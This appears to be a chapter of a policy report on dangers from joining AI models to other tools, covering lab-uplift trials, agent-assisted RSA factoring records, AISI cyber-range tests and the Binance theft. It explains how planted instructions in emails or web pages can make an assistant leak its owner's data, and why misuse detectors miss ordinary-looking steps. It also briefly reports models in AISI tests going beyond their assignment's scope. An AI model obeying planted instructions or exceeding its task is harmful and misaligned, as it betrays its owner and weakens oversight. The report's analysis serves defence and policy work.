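The participants' own reports help explain why the benefit was not larger. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. People with language models sent in their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often made mistakes. As the weeks passed, this group came to think the models had helped them less, while the group without language models grew more convinced that a model would have helped.

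The two studies probably disagree because they set different tasks. Both used models from mid-2025, so the models' age can't explain the disagreement. If finishing the laboratory work had depended equally on knowledge and on practical skill, then about four times as many people should have finished when they were four times as likely to have the right knowledge. The trial's results make an effect that large unlikely. Probably anyone with the patience and manual skill to finish could already find enough of what they needed online. Zhang and colleagues' questions were much harder to answer with a web search.

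The age of the tested models matters when applying either result to current ones. According to METR, whose researcher Luca Righetti helped run the laboratory trial, four new frontier models came out during the trial. *DRYLAB-Bench* already includes much newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra. Newer models may make fewer mistakes about materials, and people have also had more practice using language models. Righetti notes that 40% of participants never uploaded a picture to a model, although a photograph of a failed experiment may be the easiest way to ask what went wrong.

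The trial cost $1.9 million, and Righetti proposes running such studies about twice a year to check what the cheaper computer tests seem to show. This is sensible, because the result surprised most of the experts and professional forecasters who tried to predict it. A larger effect in a future trial would change their view of the danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a trial found a fivefold uplift.

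Both studies also looked at novices. Someone with a year or two of laboratory experience already has some of the practical skill that the participants lacked and might gain more from a model's advice, but neither study tested this.

### Whether physical skill is still a barrier

The laboratory trial supports an old objection to fears about AI and biology, which is that knowing what to do is not the same as being able to do it. A baker can read in a recipe to stop kneading when the dough feels right, but learns what "right" feels like only through practice. Laboratory work depends on a lot of knowledge like this, which people usually learn by watching someone else, and that may be why the participants valued videos so highly.

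Robots weaken the objection, because a robot's skill comes from its hardware and its code, and language models can write the code. The three experiments in *ABC-Bench* didn't require manual skill, but they covered only one routine procedure, and a person set up the machine. AutoLabs completed two of five experiments, and AutoDNA worked with a particular set of instruments that people prepared and maintained. For now, robots can replace manual skill in some standard steps, but people still have to prepare the materials and fix jams and leaks.

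Language models and much of the biological software are widely available, but a large automated laboratory is expensive, and its owner controls who can use it. A company that runs one for customers can ask who they are, review their orders, and refuse to fill them. The premise that every part is easy to get is therefore false for work that needs such a laboratory.

People without laboratory skills could more easily automate work that a small robot can do. *ABC-Bench* used an inexpensive benchtop robot, and someone who owns one can run a job without an operator who might refuse it. If a common standard lets any agent control several such machines at once, an unskilled person could automate more of the work without asking anyone. A trial that gave novices a robot as well as a language model would show how much of the work they can now automate.

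## Joining AI agents to ordinary computer tools

An agent that works only with software doesn't need anyone to refill its supplies or clear a jam. It can also write the code that connects one program to another, which the students wrote themselves in I-XRAY. In September 2026, coding agents wrote this kind of code for a famous problem in arithmetic.

### The factoring records

Factoring a number means finding the smaller whole numbers that multiply to make it. It is easy to multiply 83 by 97 and get 8,051, but finding 83 and 97 from 8,051 takes a search. The encryption method RSA, which dates from 1977, relies on this difference. Each user publishes the product of two very large prime numbers and keeps the primes secret, because anyone who knew them could read the user's messages or forge the user's signature. Since 1991 researchers have tried to factor a published list of challenge numbers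 to see how large an RSA number has to be to be secure.

In 2020 a French and American team factored a number of 829 bits (binary digits), or 250 decimal digits. The work took the equivalent of 2,700 years on a single processor core, spread over tens of thousands of machines, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). The team used CADO-NFS, free software from the French research institute Inria. Their public record stood until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number. On 19 September Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number. Weis's *RSA-896* (2026) gives the two primes, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

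All three computations used an old method, the number field sieve, which dates from around 1990 and looks for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the target number. For 8,051 this is easy, since 8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97. Trial and error won't find such a pair for a number with 260 digits, so the sieve collects billions of small arithmetical facts, called relations, and then solves a huge system of equations to find a set of relations that multiply together into squares.

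Lu's main change was to move the heavy work from ordinary processors to graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that the run used about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000. More than three quarters of that time was spent collecting 13.85 billion relations. The main computation took about two weeks, so about 350 GPUs were running at once on average. Weis used up to 2,048 high-end chips, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026), and ran the job on otherwise idle machines.

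By a standard estimate of the sieve's running time, the 862-bit number is about 2.6 times as hard to factor as the 829-bit one, and the 896-bit number is about 2.6 times as hard again. Lu estimates that the GPU version collects relations at about a tenth of the best previously published cost, which is enough to offset both increases. The saving is far too small to offset the increase for the 2,048-bit numbers that protect most of the web, which are about 35 billion times as hard to factor as the 896-bit record by the same running-time estimate. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the question, gives the same figure.

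*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports Weis's view that older systems still using 1,024-bit keys are vulnerable to many organisations that own large numbers of GPUs. That seems right, because at Lu's efficiency 2,048 chips would need roughly six months to factor a 1,024-bit number.

### What the agents added

Cognition's coding agent, Devin, helped write and speed up the GPU code, tune the settings and organise the runs. Weis worked with Claude. The two men chose the targets and had the hardware, and other people had already supplied the algorithm and the free software. More than a decade earlier, *Cofactorization on Graphics Processing Units* had already described running one part of the sieve on a graphics card.

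Nobody had done this before, probably because few people know both number theory and GPU programming, and the cash prizes for the challenge numbers ended in 2007. If so, the agents made a tedious engineering job manageable for one person. But GPUs had also become faster and far more plentiful since 2020, and nobody has repeated the work with the same engineers and chips but no agents. The records show that the combination works, but we don't know how long a good team would have taken without AI.

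It was also hard for outsiders to tell that AI was involved, because a pair of prime numbers looks the same however someone found it. Scientific American at first reported that Lu had apparently used no AI, though it noted some conflicting accounts. Lu's technical write-up on 9 September then described what the agents had done.

Experts working without AI made what may be the more original advance that month. Researchers including Nadia Heninger, who had also worked on the 2020 record, found a way to forge some RSA signatures without factoring the number, though it works only under unusual conditions. Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) reports that they wrote all the code by hand and used no GPUs, and that Heninger thought both AI and GPUs would "almost certainly" cut the cost further. iXBT's *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports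 that in November, agents from Google DeepMind, working with researchers at Inria and the University of California San Diego, went beyond engineering to improve the method for attacking many 1,024-bit keys together, and cut the average cost of each additional key thirtyfold.

In the factoring records, the AI was the integrator, or at least the integrator's main assistant. Once the agents had finished the GPU code, it was an ordinary program that anyone with the chips could run without a model. A company that monitors how customers use its model could have noticed the agents writing the program, but it would not see anyone running it later.

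### Tests on simulated company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether agents can break into a whole computer network. It uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that experts build for the purpose. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports the results from May, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports those published in December.

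| Range | What it simulates | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | a weakly defended company network, with a planned route of 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | an industrial control system, with a planned route of 7 steps | Claude Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | a hardened company network, with no planned route | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

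Zero Energy is the most striking result because its builders tried to leave no way in. AISI spent five months on it with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. AISI's experts foresaw this capability clearly enough to build a test for it, but, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports, they predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra did succeed, and its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

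Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, as it explains in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. One standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates. A setup error also gave the models access to internal systems that they should have had to gain for themselves, although they still had no passwords or other credentials.

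The models also had no internet connection and no human help, which made the task harder. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI thought a better scaffold or a bigger budget could improve the results.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, so its true success rate on this network is very probably above 78%. The result is much weaker evidence about other networks, because AISI tested only one of this kind, and it was small, with no cloud services and no real users. Peter Haigh, a senior NCSC official, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. The setup error somewhat supports his view, because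 specialists made it in a network they had spent five months securing, and a busy company's network probably contains several such mistakes.

The disabled safeguards matter a good deal for now. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests of attempts to get around its rules on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But such safeguards don't bind users of open-weight models. AISI estimates that these models are four to six months behind the best closed ones, so Haigh expects them to reach similar cyber abilities during 2027.

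### How much comes from the model

A language model that cannot operate a computer can only describe a break-in, and security software does nothing until somebody runs it. So by the earlier measure of joint gain, almost all of the Zero Energy result comes from joining the two, and we cannot sensibly credit a share to each. Testers can still change one part, keep the rest the same and see how the result changes.

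Changing the model makes a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while both Astra models solved it in every run they completed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, found a similar pattern on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the challenges in the most difficult group.

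Agents can also do more when the same model has a larger budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In an AISI study reported in The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, about 8% of cyber tasks took more than 10 million tokens to solve, and no model solved The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. The extra tokens helped most where the agent could check its own work, for example by running code. A larger budget therefore helps an agent more when it has good tools, and a test that limits the budget can underestimate what the tools add.

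Experiments that change only the tools are rarer. In the best one, Singer, Lucas and colleagues tested language models on ten simulated networks in early 2025. When the models had to type their own commands, none of them, large or small, fully succeeded on any network. The researchers then added a program that turned general instructions into correct commands. With it, even some smaller models fully succeeded on five of the ten networks, so the added tool mattered more than model size in this experiment.

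The models in that study were much weaker than today's, and their main problem was getting the details of commands right. The Astra models seldom need help with this, and AISI saw them build and repair their own tools during the Zero Energy test. This fits the view of Goemans and colleagues that simple add-ons matter less as models improve. It also counts against the wider argument that tests of single models miss joint capabilities, because the standard security tools AISI gave each model were enough to reveal the danger. That argument is stronger for weaker models, which are often open-weight, because a clever addition by an outsider can turn their failure into success.

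### How an assistant can expose its owner

Joining a model to other software can also endanger the person who does it. The risk is greatest when an assistant has three abilities:

- It can read private data, such as its owner's email.
- It takes in text from outsiders, such as web pages or incoming messages.
- It can send information to other people.

A language model receives its owner's instructions and everyone else's text in the same form, and it can't reliably tell which it should obey. This creates a risk when an assistant can access private data, read text from outsiders, and send data out. A stranger can email it an instruction to send them the owner's private data, and it may comply. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents this kind of leak. The programmer Simon Willison named the combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025.

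In the closure method, this is a single rule with three inputs. An assistant with only two of them is safe from this particular leak, but not from every harm. For example, one that reads outside text and can send messages might still send spam in its owner's name.

Owners often wrongly think they have removed an ability. An assistant that can't send email but can open any web address can still pass information to whoever runs the site, which is one reason to limit the addresses it may open. Training the model to ignore planted instructions gives limited protection. If it ignores 99% of them, and each attempt is independent, a stranger who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. It is safer to take one ability away, or to make the assistant ask before it sends anything to a new recipient.

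An assistant with broad access also makes ordinary software flaws more serious. Meta's assistant, Muse, asks Mac users for access to the microphone, screen, disk, calendar and other data. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that researchers found a setting in Muse that other programs could change without the user's approval. Whoever controlled that setting could use all of the assistant's permissions. The flaw was in the program around the model, so testing the model would not have found it.

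Models in earlier AISI cyber tests went beyond the scope of their assignment with no outsider involved, though they broke no explicit prohibition (Bruce Schneier, *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities*, Schneier on Security, 2026).

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). According to a Futurism report on Binance's own investigation, the thieves prepared for months, holding sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

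The AI tool used in the theft belonged to Binance. Security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that this was the only new thing about the theft, because the other steps needed no AI. On this view, calling the theft an AI attack is misleading, since the important AI was the victim's.

Segal is probably right about the attackers' skill. The FBI blamed the same North Korean operation for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, and nobody has reported that it hijacked an AI tool there. But the number of new steps doesn't show how much the tool mattered. The theft would have failed without it if it was the only way past some barrier, but if the thieves could have deceived one more employee instead, it only saved them some time. An investigator would have to know what else the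 thieves could have tried to tell which was true. Either way, a company deciding whether to connect such a tool should ask what an intruder could do with it, as well as what its staff could.

### Defenders combine tools too

Defenders can use the same parts, and they have some advantages. They can inspect their own source code and settings openly, and can start before a product goes on sale. AISI had several models examine a cloud system for weaknesses, and reports that one found a five-step path that could have let an ordinary user reach other people's data. The search cost less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

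Automated repair of software flaws has also made progress. In August 2025, DARPA, the American defence research agency, held the final of a two-year contest for systems that find and fix flaws without human help. The teams joined language models to older tools, such as programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it crash. Their systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. Later that year, Google DeepMind announced that its repair agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, with people reviewing each fix before it was submitted.

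Attackers can gain even when AI tools speed up attackers and defenders equally, because a fix protects nobody until people install it. Suppose an attacker and a defender each take 100 days on average to find a certain flaw, and the defender's customers need another 30 days to install the fix. If the time each side needs is random, with a constant chance of success each day, the attacker has a 63% chance of finding the flaw before customers install the fix. If AI tools cut both averages to 10 days, that chance rises to 98%, because an attacker who doesn't find the flaw first will almost always find it during the 30 days that follow. If customers then take one day to install the fix instead of 30, the chance falls to 55%.

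The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, and to disconnect old systems that nobody can update. They also illustrate the value of finding flaws before software is released, since attackers can't exploit a flaw that the developer has already fixed. Open-weight models lag closed ones by four to six months, which gives defenders with access to the best models some time to find flaws first, at least against attackers who have to rely on open ones.

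It is hard to say whether attackers or defenders are gaining more from AI agents. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. No agency can count the break-ins that were prevented because a defender's AI agent found the weakness first.

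## Watching for new combinations after release

Integrators keep connecting AI models to other technology long after a developer has finished testing. Whether anyone notices a dangerous combination depends on who records each step and whether anyone puts those records together.

### Who can see what

Suppose Ana is planning a surprise party for a retiring colleague. She asks a chatbot to write the invitation, uses a booking program to find a restaurant, looks up thirty former workmates in an online directory, and writes to them through a messaging app.

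| Who | What they can see |
|---|---|
| The model's maker | a request for a cheerful invitation |
| The tool's maker | a search for a table for thirty |
| The owner of the data | thirty address lookups by one customer |
| The platform | thirty messages from one account, perhaps encrypted |
| The integrator (Ana) | everything |
| The state | nothing, unless somebody reports it or a court orders a company to hand over its records |

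The directory company has the most reason to be curious, because a burglar might look up thirty addresses, but many of its customers do the same for good reasons. Each step in identifying the owner of a pseudonymous account looks just as ordinary on its own.

If Ana gives the whole job to an agent, the model issues every command and reads every result, so the company hosting the model could have a nearly complete record of the party. The claim that each firm sees only a fragment is therefore stronger for systems people assemble by hand than for agents that run on one company's model.

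Requests to an open-weight model stay on the user's own computer, so the model's maker may know how many people downloaded it but not what any of them asked it. The directory company would still see Ana's thirty lookups. But if the model, the tools and the data are all on one private machine, nobody outside has any record.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which a customer in China used Claude to build military targeting software and connected the software to another model running on an internal network. Anthropic could study what Claude had done, but it had no record of the other model's work.

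### Why most alarms are false

Companies that do have records can't read them all, so they use automatic detectors. Suppose customers send a model one million requests, of which ten are harmful. The detector catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. On average it produces

- true alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- false alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

so the share of flags that are right is 9.9 / 1,010, or about 1%. If a person needs ten minutes to check each flag, finding those ten requests takes about four working weeks.

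Catching more of the harmful requests would hardly change this, since even if the detector caught all ten, only about 1% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.001% would help far more, because there would then be only about ten false alarms alongside the ten true ones. The company could get the same result by running the original detector only on requests that used one sensitive tool, if there were 10,000 of these and they included all ten harmful ones. Applying a second check with the same error rates to the flags from the full search would raise the share that were correct to about 91%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first detector's. If both react to the names of viruses, for example, they will both wrongly flag the same virologist.

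Judging customers instead of single requests also helps. Suppose 10,000 customers sent 100 requests each, and all ten harmful requests came from one customer. If false alarms were random, the chance that even one innocent customer collected five flags would be less than one in a thousand, while the harmful customer would almost certainly collect that many. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes this kind of approach, which looks at patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions". Real false alarms are not random, though, and the virologist may well collect more flags than any other customer.

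Narrowing the search also has limits. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

All of this assumes that harmful requests look harmful. When each step of a combined job looks ordinary, the detector may flag those steps no more often than any other request. If it flags 0.1% of ordinary requests, it would have only about a 1% chance of flagging any of the ten.

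### What the threat reports show

Developers now publish regular accounts of the misuse they find. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks in under two years. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) covers cases including a large extortion operation and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware.

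Six weapons cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report are the best evidence that one firm can notice a dangerous combination. In the past, governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators uncovered such work, often from recovered hardware. Anthropic found these cases in its own records. In one case, a small team in Russia, apparently freelancers, was building a swarm of attack drones and used Claude to write software for the drones' coordination, cameras, chips and onboard language model. Because Claude was helping to join the parts, Anthropic's investigators could see much of the design. The team started in mid-May 2026 and the report covers cases disrupted by August, so detection took three and a half months at most.

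In another case, a group in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket and came back to Claude within hours to work out why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation software that could run without Claude, just as the factoring programs could run without the agents that helped write them.

In a third case, a buyer in Russia used Claude to request quotes, write tender documents and look up suppliers, tasks that Anthropic says "seem individually mundane". But the buyer also had Claude write briefings for a director that openly described a plan to get around European trade controls. Without those briefings, Anthropic would have had little more than routine purchasing documents to judge.

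These cases are evidence against the strong claim that single firms can't detect joint capabilities. They don't show how often firms succeed, because nobody can list the cases that everyone missed. Anthropic also chose its most notable and novel cases, so they don't represent even the cases it caught.

OpenAI's cases show more clearly that a model's maker can't see everything its users do with other tools. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that people who misuse AI typically combine it with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes with other AI models. One user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. OpenAI learned that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT only because the user returned about two weeks later and asked it to polish a progress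 report.

The social media platforms could see other parts of that campaign. The user said the platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, and the posts that OpenAI could find had very few views.

Platforms can also see how large an account's audience is. In a Russian operation, one prompt to ChatGPT produced seven short posts, six of which appeared on X under different accounts. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827. Since the same prompt produced all the posts, the difference was probably due to the accounts, which X could examine much more easily than OpenAI could.

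Even the people working on an operation may not understand all of it. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* describes a Russian operation in Latin America that used a supposed research centre, where local employees may not have known that Russians were running it. OpenAI rated the operation five on a six-point scale of influence, the highest rating it has given to a campaign it disrupted.

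### Putting the fragments together

Companies can sometimes fill these gaps by telling each other what they have found. Help Net Security's *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT to run scams* (2026) reports that a tip from WhatsApp led OpenAI to a scam operation in Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to translate and draft messages, which they sent through WhatsApp and Telegram. WhatsApp could notice suspicious accounts, and OpenAI could read the scammers' requests to ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that the operation may have contacted hundreds of people, though it could not confirm the scammers' claims about how much money they took.

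In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum made a more formal arrangement, signing a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The six members taking part are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that they have exchanged collections of known ways to bypass safeguards, among other things, and used them to make their models safer. It does not report how many threats were stopped. It helps that some members own large platforms as well as models, but the group includes no face search engines or people-search sites, the companies I-XRAY depended on most.

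The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates voluntary sharing from formal reports to a government. A law that defines "incident" too broadly will send officials so many reports that they miss the serious ones, much as the 1,000 false alarms hide the ten true ones. And if sharing a warning with other firms can trigger a legal duty to report it, firms will share less. The Forum is an industry body arguing for narrow duties on its own members, but the false-alarm arithmetic supports its argument.

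A newer proposal would involve more of the companies that make and connect the parts. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reports that more than 120 technology organisations published the plan in August 2026. Members would confidentially report incidents and near misses, and reviewers would examine the model, its tools, the software around it and the suppliers. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, expects near misses to be the most useful, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news. Governments could also pool their own information. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an AI threat "fusion center", an office where agencies combine what they know.

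Other measures give companies better information about their own customers. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of molecules from animal venoms. The stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines, but some of the molecules could cause paralysis. Anthropic's detector let most of this work through, as intended, because it was meant to keep novices away from known weapons. The same work could lead to a medicine or a poison, so no detector could have determined the researcher's purpose from the requests alone. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities is through trusted-user programmes, which check who customers are and where they work.

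Agents could also carry identification. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every agent a permanent cryptographic identifier in a central register, tied to its owner's verified legal identity. Usually, with this technique, the agent signs each request with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature using the matching public key. If an agent created other agents, they would be linked to the same owner. If Ana's agent had such an identifier, the restaurant, the directory and the messaging app could establish that all three requests came from the same agent.

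They would learn this only if they compared records, and even then they would not know what the requests were for. A number plate has the same limits, though it is very useful after an accident. The proposal also covers only agents in a market that requires registration, so it would not cover an agent on a private machine that never enters such a market.

Public incident databases help people learn from known cases. The OECD's *Harvard Students Demonstrate Privacy Risks of AI-Powered Smart Glasses* is an entry on I-XRAY in a monitor that links AI incidents to news articles. An AI system wrote the summary and classified the event as actual harm, not just a hazard, and the monitor carries a notice that entries are not the OECD's official view. The entry records the industry, the people affected and the type of harm. It mentions the glasses and face recognition but not the language model or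 the people-search databases, so it would be hard to use entries like this to find other systems built from the same parts. Listing the components and who connected them would take little work and make such a database much more useful for spotting combinations.

### General intelligence as a patchwork

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider a much larger joint capability: artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any task that people routinely do. They argue that it may first appear in a network of narrower agents instead of a single model. They call this the patchwork hypothesis, which develops Drexler's idea of general ability built from many services.

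One example is a network of AI agents that produces a financial report. One agent divides up the work, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then puts together the report, which none of the four could have produced alone. The argument is that a network with enough specialists might be able to do nearly everything a person can. Companies have a reason to build such networks because specialist agents are often good enough and cost less than a top model. Common formats that let agents find and call each other make these networks easier to build. A network could reach that level gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better program for dividing up the work. It might also include people doing narrow jobs that the agents assign to them.

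The hypothesis looks weaker in one way than it did in December 2025. Tomašev and colleagues pointed out that most models failed at software tasks that would take a person more than about three hours, which left gaps for specialists to fill. The best single models can now do much longer tasks. The argument from cost still holds, but a network made of many copies of one general model is not much of a patchwork, and evaluators could learn a good deal about the network by testing that model.

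If a patchwork did form, there might be no clear moment of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for several signs:

- groups of agents routinely solve problems that no member can solve alone, in many different fields;
- the hardest task that any group can manage keeps getting harder;
- new partnerships between agents produce new kinds of ability more and more often;
- some agents settle into stable, busy clusters, which the paper calls "intelligence cores";
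- problem-solving suddenly improves while a group is also gathering resources and coordinating more closely.

It is unclear who could observe groups of agents that can do tasks no member could do alone. A testing body such as AISI could assemble groups of agents and measure the hardest task they can do, but it would be testing its own groups, not the ones businesses have built. Somebody would also have to test each member separately to know that none could do the task alone. Detecting these groups requires a record of which agents call which others. A company has that record for agents on its own systems, and a model's maker has part of it for agents that use its model, but nobody has the whole record for the open internet.

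Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade in controlled markets, separated from the open internet, where operators would log every interaction and could look for all five signs. But the framework is meant for a future network, and they concede that central oversight of large groups of agents may not be possible. Even an operator with complete records would face the base-rate problem again, because a company's invoicing agents would also form a stable, busy cluster.

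### The cost of watching, and an alternative

To join up the fragments, somebody has to keep and compare records about everyone. In the example with a million requests, reviewers read about 1,000 innocent people's requests to find ten harmful ones, and people now ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Anthropic argues that detecting biological misuse requires companies to retain some data. That is probably right, but stored data can leak, and governments can demand it.

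The monitoring system is itself a combination that someone could misuse. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a user, apparently working in support of the Chinese authorities, who asked ChatGPT to propose a system that would collect, store and analyse posts by "key persons" and send alerts. A system for catching misuse would have much the same parts. Tomašev and colleagues accept that whoever took control of the central machinery of their proposed markets could disable the safeguards or use them as a weapon.

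Researchers would be falsely flagged unusually often, because studying a danger involves many of the same questions as causing it. Customer checks reduce that problem for a biologist at a well-known university but may make it worse for one who works alone or at an institution the company has never heard of. Reviewing flags would also be harder for small firms. If the reviews take four weeks of work, a large developer can employ people to do them, but a firm with five employees would lose one of them for a month. Tomašev and colleagues recommend adjusting disclosure rules to a firm's size, which would be fairer, though a small integrator can still build a dangerous system.

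Controls on data can avoid much of this surveillance. When Joseph Cox opted out of PimEyes, I-XRAY could no longer identify him, and nobody had to read the students' requests to a language model. The opt-out would also have worked against an open-weight model on a private machine. Limits on bulk access have a similar advantage. If Ana's directory allowed each customer ten lookups a day, her invitations would go out two days later, but one customer would need more than 270 years to copy a million entries. Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to reach outside data through vetted gateways instead of browsing the web directly. A gateway keeps records too, but only of requests for that data, and its operator doesn't need to see users' other work.

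This works only when a system needs data that few people hold and nobody has copied. It would not have stopped the Astra models from breaking into AISI's simulated company network, because they needed no outside data.

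## Deciding what to prohibit and whether a ban can be enforced

A legislature that wants to stop people from using camera glasses to identify strangers, as the two Harvard students did, could ban a component, a data source, a named combination, a use or a purpose.

| Target | What the ban would forbid | Harmless activity it would also stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | camera glasses | filming a bicycle ride | phones and hidden cameras |
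| Data source | indexes of faces collected from the web | searching for stolen copies of one's own photos | a private index of one college |
| Named combination | glasses connected to a face search engine | telling a blind wearer which colleague has come in | a phone connected to the same engine |
| Use | naming a stranger from a photo without consent | a reporter naming a man filmed committing a crime | finding the address of someone whose name is known |
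| Purpose | naming a stranger in order to stalk or rob them | very little | anyone whose purpose nobody can prove |

Governments have tried all five kinds of ban on other technologies, with very different results.

### Parts and combinations of parts

The best-known restriction on a component of AI is the American export control on advanced chips. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to export the most powerful ones to China. Nvidia, the leading maker, responded by designing chips for Chinese customers that stayed just under the limit. In October 2023 the government tightened the rule, which then also covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card that many people bought to play video games.

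Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in other countries, and some bought them from smugglers. In December 2025, American prosecutors said a network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of the chips. The same day, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, one of the models the network had dealt in, to approved customers in China.

The controls did have an effect. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its main problem was the chip embargo, not money. Very few factories can make these chips, so a government can put pressure on their owners. It has no comparable way to restrict cameras or search engines.

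The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards. Data centres are hard to hide, so inspectors could easily see whether anyone was breaking the ban. But people could go on using existing data centres, and someone who has downloaded a small open-weight model doesn't need a new one to run it.

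American gun law restricts a specific combination of legal items. Pistols and shoulder stocks are each legal in most of the country, but anyone who wants to attach a stock to a pistol must first register the result with the federal government as a short-barrelled rifle. In 1992 the Supreme Court considered a pistol sold with a stock and a long barrel, which let the buyer make either an ordinary rifle or an unregistered short one. The Court decided that selling the parts together did not count as making the restricted gun, because they also had a lawful use together. By that standard, a law would cover hardly any combination of AI tools, since a camera, a search engine and a language model have many lawful uses together.

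Gun makers also found a substitute for the stock. A "brace" straps a pistol to the forearm, but many owners held it against the shoulder instead. In 2023 the government ruled that most pistols with braces were short-barrelled rifles. It had estimated that people owned about 3 million of them, but owners applied to register only about 250,000 before the deadline. A federal court struck down the rule in 2024.

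The EU AI Act also prohibits a specific combination, barring police from using live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. The rule would not have applied to the students, who weren't police, and it doesn't stop officers from searching recorded footage later.

### The EU ban on scraping faces

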